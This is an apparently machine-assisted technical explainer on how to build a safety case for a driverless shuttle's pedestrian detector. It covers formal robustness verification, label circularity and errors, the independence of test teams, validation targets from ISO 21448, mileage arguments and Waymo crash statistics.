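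Branch and bound solves this by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least as bright as x₂, then h₂ is zero. If x₂ is brighter, then h₁ is zero. Either way, m is at least 0.1. The two cases cover the whole ball, which completes the proof.

| ε | Lower bound on m from intervals | Lower bound after splitting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | Not needed | Proven |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | Proven |
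| 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Disproved: pixels of 0.7 and 0.3 give m = −0.1 |

Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 100 undecided neurons could need 2¹⁰⁰ cases. Verifiers therefore compute tighter bounds before splitting. One method, used by Qin and colleagues, bounds max(0, d) from above with a straight line. With d = x₁ − x₂ and ε = 0.1, this gives h₁ ≤ (d + 0.2)/2 and h₂ ≤ (0.2 − d)/2. Adding these cancels d and shows that h₁ + h₂ is at most 0.2, so m is at least 0.1 and the verifier doesn't have to split.

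A complete verifier keeps splitting the problem until it finds a proof or a counterexample, however long that takes. An incomplete one relies on bounds and may fail to prove a true property, but any proof it finds is valid.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

According to Qin and colleagues, nobody had successfully applied complete methods to networks with more than a few thousand parameters as of 2019. The problems have grown a great deal since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists 13 tools and 30 sets of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 25 sets. The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. But some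 of the 18 problems set for it change only a single pixel, which is much easier to analyse than changes to every pixel.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. One of the competition's organisers also ran it on 10,000 test images for each of several networks trained to make such proofs easier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Three of these networks had the following results:

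| Test images and ε | Classified correctly | Correct and proven robust | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

CIFAR-10 has 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has somewhat larger images in 200 classes. The CIFAR-10 network trained for an ε of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, classified far fewer unchanged images correctly than the one trained for 2/255. A shuttle developer who accepted a similar loss of accuracy would have a detector that resists noise but misses many more people in ordinary images.

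Proofs for object detectors are at an earlier stage because a detector also has to locate the object. The competition includes a simplified version of the detector YOLOv2, with most of the original network replaced by a much smaller one. It processes images of 52 by 52 pixels and proposes five boxes in each of 169 grid cells. The property requires at least one of these 845 boxes to identify the labelled object with enough confidence after any permitted change to the image.

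A 1,000 by 600 camera image has 222 times as many pixels. The property also applies to the network's raw output, before other software selects which boxes to report, and it allows any number of false detections.

Verifiers can also contain bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and some of its problems have known answers so that organisers can catch faulty tools. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, and it came second. A safety case that relies on a proof therefore needs evidence that the verifier is correct, for example from a second tool built independently.

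### An edge that moves by one pixel

The maximum norm is convenient for proofs but a poor measure of whether two images mean the same thing. Consider a row of six pixels that crosses the edge of a dark coat against a bright wall:

| Row | Pixel values | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 |
| Edge one pixel further right | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8 |
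| Uniform grey | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4 |

If the shuttle's camera spreads 1,000 pixels across a 60-degree view, a person 20 metres away shifts the edge by one pixel by moving just 2.3 centimetres sideways, which takes about 15 milliseconds at walking pace. Nothing important has changed, but the distance from the original is 25 times the larger ε in the CIFAR-10 results. The grey row, where the edge has vanished, is only half as far from the original.

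A larger ball would therefore make the specification worse. If it included the shifted edge, it would also include the grey row, and the detector would have to find a pedestrian in that row. Also, no network can be robust at ε = 0.5 around both an image of a pedestrian and an image of an empty road. The image halfway between any two images is within 0.5 of both, so the network would have to give two different answers for it.

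With ε = 2/255, the ball around one colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains up to 5 to the power of 1.8 million images, but none in which the person in the dark coat is one pixel further to the right.

### Data as specification

Geng and colleagues call the usual practice "data as specification", because the only stated requirement is correct behaviour close to labelled examples. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they found that even the most similar images of the same digit were much further apart than 0.05, the largest ε in the 2021 competition. Proofs of robustness within that distance of every training image would therefore cover 0% of the test images.

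They proposed defining the region by the network's internal behaviour instead. Each neuron in their networks is active if its value is positive and inactive otherwise. To find the pattern for a digit, they run all its training images through the network and record which neurons are active in at least a share δ of them and which are inactive in at least that share. A new image follows the pattern if all the recorded neurons are in their expected states.

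For the digit 1, the choice of δ had a large effect:

| δ | Test images of a 1 that follow the pattern | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 of 1,135 (99%) | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 |

A lower δ adds neurons to the pattern, so fewer images follow it. At δ = 0.99, Geng and colleagues proved that the network assigns the label 1 to every possible image that follows the pattern, however far the image is from the training images. They also proved that no image can follow the patterns of two digits at once. The 84% in their main result is the share of test images of the digit 1 that followed its pattern, the highest share for any digit. Across all ten digits, 78% of test images followed the pattern for their label.

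This is a big improvement on 0%, and Geng and colleagues describe the pattern as a candidate "machine-checkable definition of digit 1". But the definition comes from the network it is supposed to check. If the shuttle's detector has learned to treat people in grey coats as background, they probably won't produce its usual pattern for pedestrians, and the proof won't cover them. The pattern may also include images that no person would recognise as a 1. And because retraining changes the neurons, a developer can't write the pattern as a requirement before building the network.

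Patterns could be more useful as a warning on the road. When an image follows neither the pattern for a pedestrian nor the one for an empty road, the shuttle could slow down. At the MNIST rate, it would slow down for about a fifth of ordinary images, so the developer would need patterns that cover more of them.

### Errors that a proof doesn't consider

A robustness proof takes the label as given, so if the label is wrong, the proof shows that the detector reliably repeats the mistake.

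The proof also treats all wrong answers alike. Qin and colleagues point out that a self-driving car may tolerate mistaking a dog for a cat, but not mistaking a tree for another car. They extended verification to properties that weight each mistake by its seriousness. An engineer still has to choose the weights, which for the shuttle depend on the requirement for the whole vehicle.

### Changes that people can see through

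*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, by Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), replaces the norm ball with a limit based on human vision. If a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the system's decisions either.

To find the limits, the researchers showed about 2,000 people images for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether each image contained a car. They altered the images in eight ways, including blur, frost, brightness and noise, and measured each change on a scale from 0, for no visible loss of quality, to 1. For frost on ordinary photographs, people's accuracy didn't fall significantly until the change reached 0.84. Limits set this way allow much larger changes than a norm ball does.

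Hu and colleagues turned each limit into two requirements. Within the limit, the system must be at least as accurate as it is on the original images, and its answers must stay as consistent as they do under minimal changes. Testers can check consistency without labels.

None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some came close. With added noise, the accuracy of the widely used network ResNet50 fell from 99.53% to 99.08%. A similar drop in the shuttle's detection rate would be more than twice the 0.2% of people it is allowed to miss. Another network's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed.

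The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, because people's accuracy could fall slightly without the experiment detecting it, while the requirement allows no fall in the system's accuracy. The requirements also need a separate target for accuracy on the original images, because a network that always answers "no car" is perfectly consistent and does equally badly before and after a change.

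Hu and colleagues checked the requirements by sampling, so they have no proof for the changes they didn't try. The limits also depend on the images. For the small, blurry images of CIFAR-10, the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. So the shuttle's developer would have to repeat the experiment with images of pedestrians from the shuttle's own cameras.

### Proofs about light and camera movement

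Engineers can also prove properties for changes with a physical meaning. If a change in lighting raises or lowers the brightness of every pixel by the same amount b, the proof involves only one variable, b, instead of a separate change for each pixel. A rotation likewise depends only on its angle, although its effect on each pixel is more complicated to calculate.

In one set of problems in the 2026 competition, a camera moves forwards or turns indoors. The problems' developers used a dense three-dimensional scan of a room to calculate how each pixel changes with this movement. The verifier receives the lowest and highest value of each pixel in an image of only 32 by 56 pixels, and has to prove that the network still recognises the object.

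Ladner and colleagues give ten micrometres and 0.00025 degrees as examples of the camera movements covered. At 40 km/h the shuttle travels ten micrometres in less than a microsecond. Larger movements are difficult partly because the pixel ranges treat each pixel independently of its neighbours. If an edge crosses several pixels during the movement, the verifier has to consider every combination of dark and bright for those pixels, including many that no camera movement could produce.

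In another set of problems, a generative network feeds images to a digit classifier, so the proof covers a range of slanted digits. As with a learned simulator, the proof is only as realistic as the images the network generates.

### A second network as the specification

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, propose using a second neural network to supply the missing definition. Let f be the network that drives the car and g a network trained only to recognise stop signs. Engineers can then write

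if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

and ask a verifier to prove this for every possible image x. They need neither a norm ball nor a description of a stop sign in pixels. Xie and colleagues call g a specification network and suggest that regulators or testing organisations could provide such networks. They advise training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different design, so that the two don't share the same errors.

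In Xie and colleagues' experiments, f had to identify a digit or traffic sign whenever g recognised it. The verifier proved this for all the traffic-sign networks. For MNIST, it found a counterexample in every case except one, where it ran out of time. The networks were tiny, with three hidden layers of at most 12 neurons, and the traffic-sign images measured 16 by 16 pixels. The researchers think this low resolution may explain why the traffic-sign proofs succeeded.

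The rule does not constrain f when g outputs "no". If g misses a wheelchair user, f can miss her too without violating the rule, and if g never recognised anyone, every network would pass. An assessor should therefore test g on labelled images before relying on the proof.

Counterexamples are useful even if g is imperfect, because when the two networks break the rule on a real street image, at least one of them must be wrong. However, a verifier that searches all possible images may return meaningless noise. To limit the search to realistic counterexamples, Xie and colleagues suggest adding a third network that measures how closely an image resembles the training data, but the proof then depends on that network too.

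### The case for local proofs

Defenders of norm-ball proofs can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that a local proof supports one limited claim very well. Suppose sensor noise in the shuttle's camera changes each pixel by at most 2/255. For a given photograph, a proof covers every possible pattern of this noise. Testing thousands of random patterns would provide weaker evidence, because it could miss harmful patterns if they are extremely rare.

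They can also answer the finding that balls around training images covered none of the test images, because a developer can run the verifier on the test images and report the share that pass. Each pass is a proof for that image. For the CIFAR-10 network with ε = 2/255, 66.0% passed. The verifier ran out of time on another 6.6%, so the true share of test images that the network classifies correctly throughout the ball is between 66.0% and 72.6%. If the test images are a random sample, the developer can also estimate this share for new images from the same source, with a margin of about one percentage point.

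This estimate still requires labels. If the shuttle had a fast enough verifier on board, it could check each new camera image as it arrived, but nobody would have labelled that image, so the proof could show only that the detector's answer is stable. If the detector had missed someone, the verifier might prove that the detector would miss them under every permitted pattern of noise.

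## Checking that tests are independent of the data that defined the behaviour

Comparing a detector's output with labels doesn't reveal people whom both overlooked. More generally, if training and testing share a mistake about correct behaviour, a detector can pass by repeating it. This circularity can enter the shuttle's tests in several ways:

| What training and testing share | Example of an error that can't appear as a failure |
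|---|---|
| One collection of recordings, split into two sets | The developer recorded only in summer, so neither set contains winter coats |
| One labelling guide | The guide tells labellers to skip people behind glass |
| Labels from a larger model related to the detector | Both models overlook people on scooters |
| Logs that the vehicle's own perception interpreted | Perception missed a pedestrian, so the scenarios built from the log don't include her |

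A random split of one collection does suit the statistical bounds on miss rates, which hold only for images like those collected.

### A recall of 99% that is really 97%

Suppose 10,000 pedestrians appear in the shuttle's test images, and 200 of them have no label because the labelling guide excludes people standing inside glass bus shelters. The training labels followed the same guide, so the detector has learned to treat people behind glass as background, and it misses all 200.

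It finds 9,702 of the 9,800 labelled people, so the measured recall is 99%. The true recall is 9,702 / 10,000, or about 97%, and the true miss rate is three times the measured one. In general, if the guide omits a share q of pedestrians, the measured recall is r, and the detector finds a share r₀ of the omitted people, then

true recall = (1 − q) × r + q × r₀

Testers can calculate only r from the labels. With 9,800 labelled people, the 95% margin around an estimate of 99% is about 0.2 percentage points. With a hundred times as many, the margin shrinks to 0.02 points but the estimate is still 99%, so more testing under the same guide makes the developer more confident in the wrong number. If a later version of the detector learned to find the people in bus shelters, the test would count them as 200 false alarms, and the developer might reject the better version.

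### New images under the old rules

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured how accuracy changes when only the test images change. Researchers had used the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets for almost ten years. The team built new versions by taking new images from the original sources and following the original labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The model with the best original ImageNet score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and sampling error could account for only about one point of this drop.

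Recht and colleagues concluded that models scored lower on their new test images because those images were slightly harder. If the cause had been researchers tuning their models to the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most, but the ranking hardly changed and the better models tended to lose less. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest candidate images, they recovered almost the original ImageNet scores.

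This result is reassuring for a developer who wants to know which of two detectors is better, but it is a problem for a safety case, which needs the miss rate itself, because small differences in how people selected images changed the score by more than ten points. The experiment also couldn't have revealed a mistake in the labelling instructions, since the researchers deliberately reused them.

### Models that tie on the test set

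Even correct labels can leave important behaviour undecided. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of the classifier ResNet50 on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. On the ordinary test set, their mean accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test set did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated images.

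"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" defines a training process as underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. It reports this problem in ten models that look for eye disease in retinal photographs. The models differed more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the ordinary test set.

After retraining, the shuttle's detector may have the same recall as before but behave differently in fog or with a replacement camera, which is another reason for the developer to repeat all the tests.

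### New labels on old images

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) kept the images and replaced the labels, the reverse of the ImageNet experiment. One of their four datasets was KITTI, a widely used collection of street images. Annotators marked every object they could see, and at least 11 people then judged the class of each one. The number of labelled objects rose by 60%, from 39,597 to 63,348.

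The researchers then scored several detectors against both sets of labels. The scores are average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Detector | Trained on KITTI's original labels | Score on original labels | Score on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | Yes | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | Yes | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Yes | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO | No | 29.2 | 39.4 |

The detectors trained on KITTI had learned to follow its labelling rules as well as to recognise its objects. Grounding DINO had not learned those rules, and it probably gained because some of its "false alarms" were real but unlabelled objects. On the other three datasets the changes were much smaller, and the ranking stayed largely the same.

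The KITTI result exaggerates the problem for safety, because the new labels include objects in regions that the original labels had marked "don't care", and many of the additions are tiny. If we count only objects at least 40 pixels tall that annotators identified with at least 80% agreement, 961 were missing, equal to 2.4% of the original number. Objects of that size still matter, because a 1.8-metre adult is 40 pixels tall in images from the shuttle's camera at about 39 metres.

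### Labels from a larger model

Many developers would like to replace human labellers with a large model that already recognises thousands of kinds of object. Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025) tested three such models in *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*. Some of the team worked for Voxel51, which sells tools for managing image data. The researchers estimated that labelling 70,000 driving images from the Berkeley DeepDrive collection would cost 29 cents in computing time, compared with about $46,000 for a commercial labelling service.

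The researchers trained small detectors on the automatic labels and scored them against human ones. These are the results for one labelling model, YOLO-World, with average precision on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Class | Trained on human labels | Trained on automatic labels |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.511 | 0.427 |
| Bicycle | 0.333 | 0.249 |
| Rider | 0.313 | 0.000 |
| Motorcycle | 0.320 | 0.000 |

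At this setting, 80% of the automatic labels were correct, but they covered only 25% of the objects that people had labelled. Some of the labelling models never used the label "rider". Griffin and colleagues suspect that the word is too ambiguous and suggest a more descriptive prompt. They consider automatic labelling a workable alternative overall, though the gap between automatic and human labels was widest on these driving images.

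The zeros were visible only because people had labelled the test images. If the same model had labelled those too, the test set would have contained no riders, and nobody could have calculated a score for riders.

A more detailed prompt may not be enough. In *AutoExpert*, Ma, Hua and Kong (2025) gave automatic labelling systems the class descriptions that human labellers had used for nuScenes, a driving dataset, along with a few example images per class. Their best system reached a mean average precision of 25.4 out of 100 at placing three-dimensional boxes in lidar data. One difficulty is that labelling guides differ from everyday language. In nuScenes, the box around a bicycle includes its rider.

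### Scenarios from the vehicle's own logs

Engineers who turn driving logs into scenarios usually start from the positions and speeds that perception software calculated. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) compared such data with independent observations. The Waymo dataset contains 103,354 clips of 20 seconds each. Software calculated the movements in them after the drives, using both earlier and later frames to smooth each path.

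For comparison, the researchers filmed driverless taxis in Phoenix from a helicopter. They also used software to extract the vehicles' paths, but measured the software's errors by hand at known points on the road. Vehicles followed each other more closely and braked more abruptly in the helicopter data than in the Waymo data. A simulator calibrated on the Waymo data alone could therefore make traffic so gentle that the shuttle passes tests it would fail in real traffic.

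Smoothing is only one possible cause. The Waymo recordings were made in several cities before 2021, while the helicopter flew in 2023, and the taxis' software had changed in between. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these effects. The comparison also covered vehicle motion, so it doesn't show how many pedestrians are missing from the logs.

### Separate teams make similar mistakes

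The natural remedy is to have a second team collect and label the test data. An experiment on ordinary software suggests how much independence this provides. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities each write a program, from the same specification, to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, then ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases.

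The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. Two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds the results. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The common faults the researchers examined involved programs from both universities, so working at different universities didn't prevent them.

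Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed it. They had tested one small program and concluded only that engineers can't multiply the versions' failure rates as if the versions failed independently, not that multiple versions are useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments can't establish independence for software that must almost never fail. The question is topical again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce, as *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports.

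Labelling teams have the same problem. Suppose two teams each label 9,800 of the shuttle's 10,000 pedestrians, and both overlook the same 100 people in dark doorways. Then 9,700 people have a label from both teams, so the second team found about 99% of the people labelled by the first. If an auditor assumes that it also found 99% of everyone, the estimated total is 9,800 × 9,800 / 9,700, or about 9,901 people. Together the teams labelled 9,900, so the auditor would conclude that one person is missing instead of 100.

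### Evidence from outside the dataset

A second team is more useful if it writes its own labelling guide and does not see the first team's labels. Penquitt and colleagues found that annotators sometimes favour a class that someone has already suggested. A suggestion raised the share of votes for that class by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects, but there was no such increase on KITTI.

Testing on another organisation's dataset changes the places, cameras, labellers and labelling guide all at once. *Descriptor* (2026) reports such tests for detecting people in infrared and colour images. Detectors trained on LLVIP did poorly on the other datasets, although LLVIP is far larger than most of them. But a low score can be hard to interpret because it mixes differences in appearance with differences in the lists of classes (*Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under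 Domain Specificity*, 2026). If the shuttle's detector labels a cyclist "person" and the other dataset includes her in the bicycle's box, the test records an error even though the detector found her.

A different sensor can reveal people whom the labellers couldn't see in the camera image, as well as labels for things that aren't there. Ma and colleagues compared lidar labels in another driving dataset, PandaSet, with the camera images and found many boxes with no corresponding object, so they relabelled the data. But a lidar on the shuttle's roof can't see through a parked van any better than the camera can, and someone still has to decide which lidar points belong to a person.

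Finding label errors with a second detector takes less effort. Penquitt and colleagues took Grounding DINO's detections that matched no label and ranked them by confidence. With the best cut-off, this found 62% of the label errors in KITTI, and 57% of the flagged cases were real errors. On Cityscapes, another set of street images, the figures were 44% and 28%. The developer could use this method to correct many labels, but not to show that few errors remain.

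Sealed test sets, which developers can't inspect, address a different problem, which is that the version with the best test result may just have been lucky. Suppose the developer trains 100 versions of the detector that all miss 0.2% of pedestrians, and tests each on the same 10,000 people. The average version misses 20, but if their errors are independent, the best will probably miss only about 10. The developer would then report about half the true miss rate. A final test on sealed data would correct this. Recht and colleagues wanted a second test set that had been kept hidden for years, but they knew of none for ImageNet or CIFAR-10. Sealing doesn't correct wrong labels, and it may make them harder to find because fewer people look at the images.

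Collisions don't depend on labels. If the shuttle hits someone whom the labelling guide excluded, the collision is still evident. But collisions are a slow and harmful source of evidence. Suppose the shuttle meets 500 pedestrians a day, misses one in 1,000, and hits one in every 100 it misses. It would run for 200 days on average before the first collision. Near misses are more common, but if the shuttle's own perception has to report them, they aren't independent of the labels.

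### Every test needs some standard

If the labelling guide omits people in bus shelters, testing on more images labelled under that guide will never reveal the omission. A developer could rightly reply that all testing relies on a standard, and that even a brake test relies on a tape measure, which has to be checked against another one. But measuring the same distance with a second tape will probably reveal an error in the first. An assessor should therefore ask whether anyone could notice an error in the standard.

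To test directly whether the checks are independent of the data, the developer could remove every label for people with umbrellas from copies of the training and test sets, retrain the detector, and give the result to the people who run the checks without telling them what changed. If the detector misses people with umbrellas but still passes every check, a real omission of the same kind would also have gone unnoticed.

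## Estimating the remaining risk and making the safety case

Even if the people who check the shuttle share none of its developer's mistakes, they won't find every failure. Someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for the shuttle to carry passengers, and has to defend that decision to an assessor.

### From an acceptance criterion to a validation target

Under ISO 21448, developers set an acceptance criterion for how much risk is reasonable. The criterion can be a comparison, for example that the shuttle must injure no more people per kilometre than human-driven minibuses on the same streets. Like an average miss rate, an overall injury rate could hide harm to small groups such as wheelchair users, so developers can add separate criteria for them.

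From the criterion, developers derive a validation target that a test team can check, such as a distance the shuttle must drive without a certain kind of failure. An annex to the 2022 edition links the two with a product:

A = R × P(E) × P(C) × P(S)

A is the accepted rate of harm, and R is the rate of the hazardous behaviour. P(E) is the probability that the behaviour happens where it can hurt someone, P(C) is the probability that nobody then prevents the collision, and P(S) is the probability that the collision causes harm of the stated severity.

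Suppose the criterion allows one serious injury to a pedestrian per 10 million kilometres, and the hazardous behaviour is a failure to brake for a visible person near the shuttle's path. In 10% of these failures the person is on a collision course, half of those people don't get out of the way, and 40% of the collisions cause a serious injury. The three probabilities multiply to 0.02, so the shuttle may fail to brake at most once per 200,000 kilometres. Driving 600,000 kilometres without such a failure would support that rate with 95% confidence, by the same zero-failure bound that applies to labelled pedestrians. Showing the injury rate directly would take 30 million kilometres without a serious injury.

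Ten shuttles that each drive 150 kilometres a day would need 400 days to reach the target. But the saving depends on three estimated probabilities. If each is really 1.5 times the estimate, the target should have been two million kilometres. Testers must also notice every failure to brake, and they can't rely on the shuttle's own perception logs for that.

This driving also supports the argument about unknown hazardous scenarios. The shuttle encounters things in the district that nobody put in the scenario library, so the measured failure rate includes failures from causes that nobody has identified. Under ISO 21448, developers should also search for new triggering conditions and keep monitoring the vehicle after release.

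### 275 million miles without a death

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Americans then suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With that rate written as λ = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, the zero-failure bound gives the distance n that automated cars must drive without a death for 95% confidence that their own rate is no higher:

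n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − λ) ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died during that time, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Even if the cars were ten times safer than average, there would be a 26% chance of at least one death in the first 275 million miles.

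Measuring the death rate takes far longer than bounding it. An estimate within 20% of the true rate requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Developers therefore can't establish the death rate by driving before release.

### What driverless crash records can show

One company has now driven almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's distance. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from its published rates and differences:

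| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

The result for all injuries is statistically very strong. The result for serious injuries is based on only three crashes, but so many more were expected that the 95% interval for the reduction is still roughly 85% to 99%.

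Waymo's cars haven't driven far enough to show whether their death rate is lower than that of human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance, and average drivers would have had a 5% chance of causing none. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to test fatal crashes separately, and counts them together with serious injuries. Its cars have almost certainly passed the 275-million-mile mark since June, but Kalra and Paddock's conclusion would follow only if nobody had died and the cars had remained the same throughout.

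These are the company's own figures, although it publishes the data and has described the methods in peer-reviewed papers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, separately analyzed about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that weren't real crashes, leaving 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles. They judged that a person would have reported 22% of these to the police. That included 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

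The reduction was 68% for all crashes and 81% for crashes with injuries, the latter close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The agreement is reassuring, but the two analyses aren't fully independent, because both use crash reports that the companies file with the federal government and mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate for them. Results also varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

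Critics also object to the comparison with average drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the argument that many people drive old cars or drive while distracted, so the figures may mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles partly addresses this objection. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars alone explain little of the difference.

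This record shows the shuttle's developer that an automated vehicle can injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. It provides hardly any evidence about the shuttle, which has different cameras and software and runs on different streets. Before deploying a new release, Waymo uses a safety case, not this record, to decide whether the release is safe enough.

### Common hazards and rare ones

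Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon and the main author of UL 4600, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that a developer can't always tell from a failure rate how much work is left. Suppose one vehicle has ten hazards, meaning kinds of situations it can't yet handle safely, and meets each once per million miles. Another has 10,000 hazards and meets each once per billion miles. Both vehicles meet a hazard ten times per million miles.

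If a vehicle meets a hazard r times per mile on average, the probability of meeting it at least once in m miles is 1 − e^(−rm). After ten million miles, this probability is 99.995% for each hazard of the first vehicle and about 1% for each hazard of the second.

| | Ten common hazards | 10,000 rare hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous encounters in ten million miles | About 100 | About 100 |
| Different hazards met | Almost certainly all 10 | About 100 |
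| Encounters per million miles if the developer fixes every hazard met | Less than 0.001 | 9.9 |

Fixing ten problems would remove almost all the risk from the first vehicle, while fixing a hundred would reduce the second vehicle's risk by only 1%. This assumes that each repair works and causes no new problem, which is optimistic for a neural network.

Even in 271.3 million miles, a fleet would meet only about 24% of the rare hazards. Waymo's crash rates are still a good guide to what the same cars will do on the same streets, because they include crashes from rare hazards as well as common ones. Koopman's argument is a problem for a developer who starts with an unacceptable rate and hopes to reach an acceptable one by fixing each failure as it occurs. It also matters when a fleet moves to a new city, which may have different rare hazards.

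A developer can tell from the test log which vehicle is closer to reality. The first vehicle would meet each hazard about ten times. The second would meet nearly all of its hazards only once, so the Good–Turing estimate would put about 99% of its hazardous encounters in classes not yet seen. As with scenario classes, this check works only if engineers describe the hazards in enough detail.

### When the software changes

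The shuttles need 400 days to reach their validation target. If the developer retrains the detector every 90 days, each version drives only 135,000 kilometres. Driving that distance without a failure supports a claim of at most one failure per 45,000 kilometres, but the requirement is at most one per 200,000. Adding up the kilometres from every version would reach the target, but most of them would come from versions of the detector that the shuttles no longer use.

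Waymo pools data across its software releases, arguing that smaller groups have less statistical power and that researchers also pool data across manufacturers when they study emergency braking. Pooling makes sense for estimating the service's effect on road safety so far, but it doesn't show whether the latest release is safe.

A Bayesian analysis offers a compromise. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the developer believes about the failure rate, and updates it with new evidence. The developer can put the old version's record into the prior at a reduced weight w between 0 and 1. Suppose the old detector completed 600,000 kilometres without a failure, the new one has completed 135,000, and every failure rate was equally plausible before either drove. The evidence is then worth 135,000 + w × 600,000 kilometres:

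| Weight w of the old evidence | Equivalent distance | Failure rate supported with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 135,000 km | At most one per 45,000 km |
| 0.5 | 435,000 km | At most one per 145,000 km |
| 1 | 735,000 km | At most one per 245,000 km |

The developer needs a weight of at least 0.78 to meet the target, but the mathematics alone can't justify that number. A change to the shuttle's door software might justify a weight close to 1. Retraining the detector might not, because D'Amour and colleagues found variation between retrained copies of a network. After retraining, the old evidence might therefore deserve a high weight in clear daylight and almost none in fog.

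Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping a separate record for each situation, defined by conditions such as rain and light. With s successes and f failures in a situation, and no initial preference for either, their method gives

uncertainty = 2 / (s + f + 2)

expected failure rate = (f + 1) / (s + f + 2)

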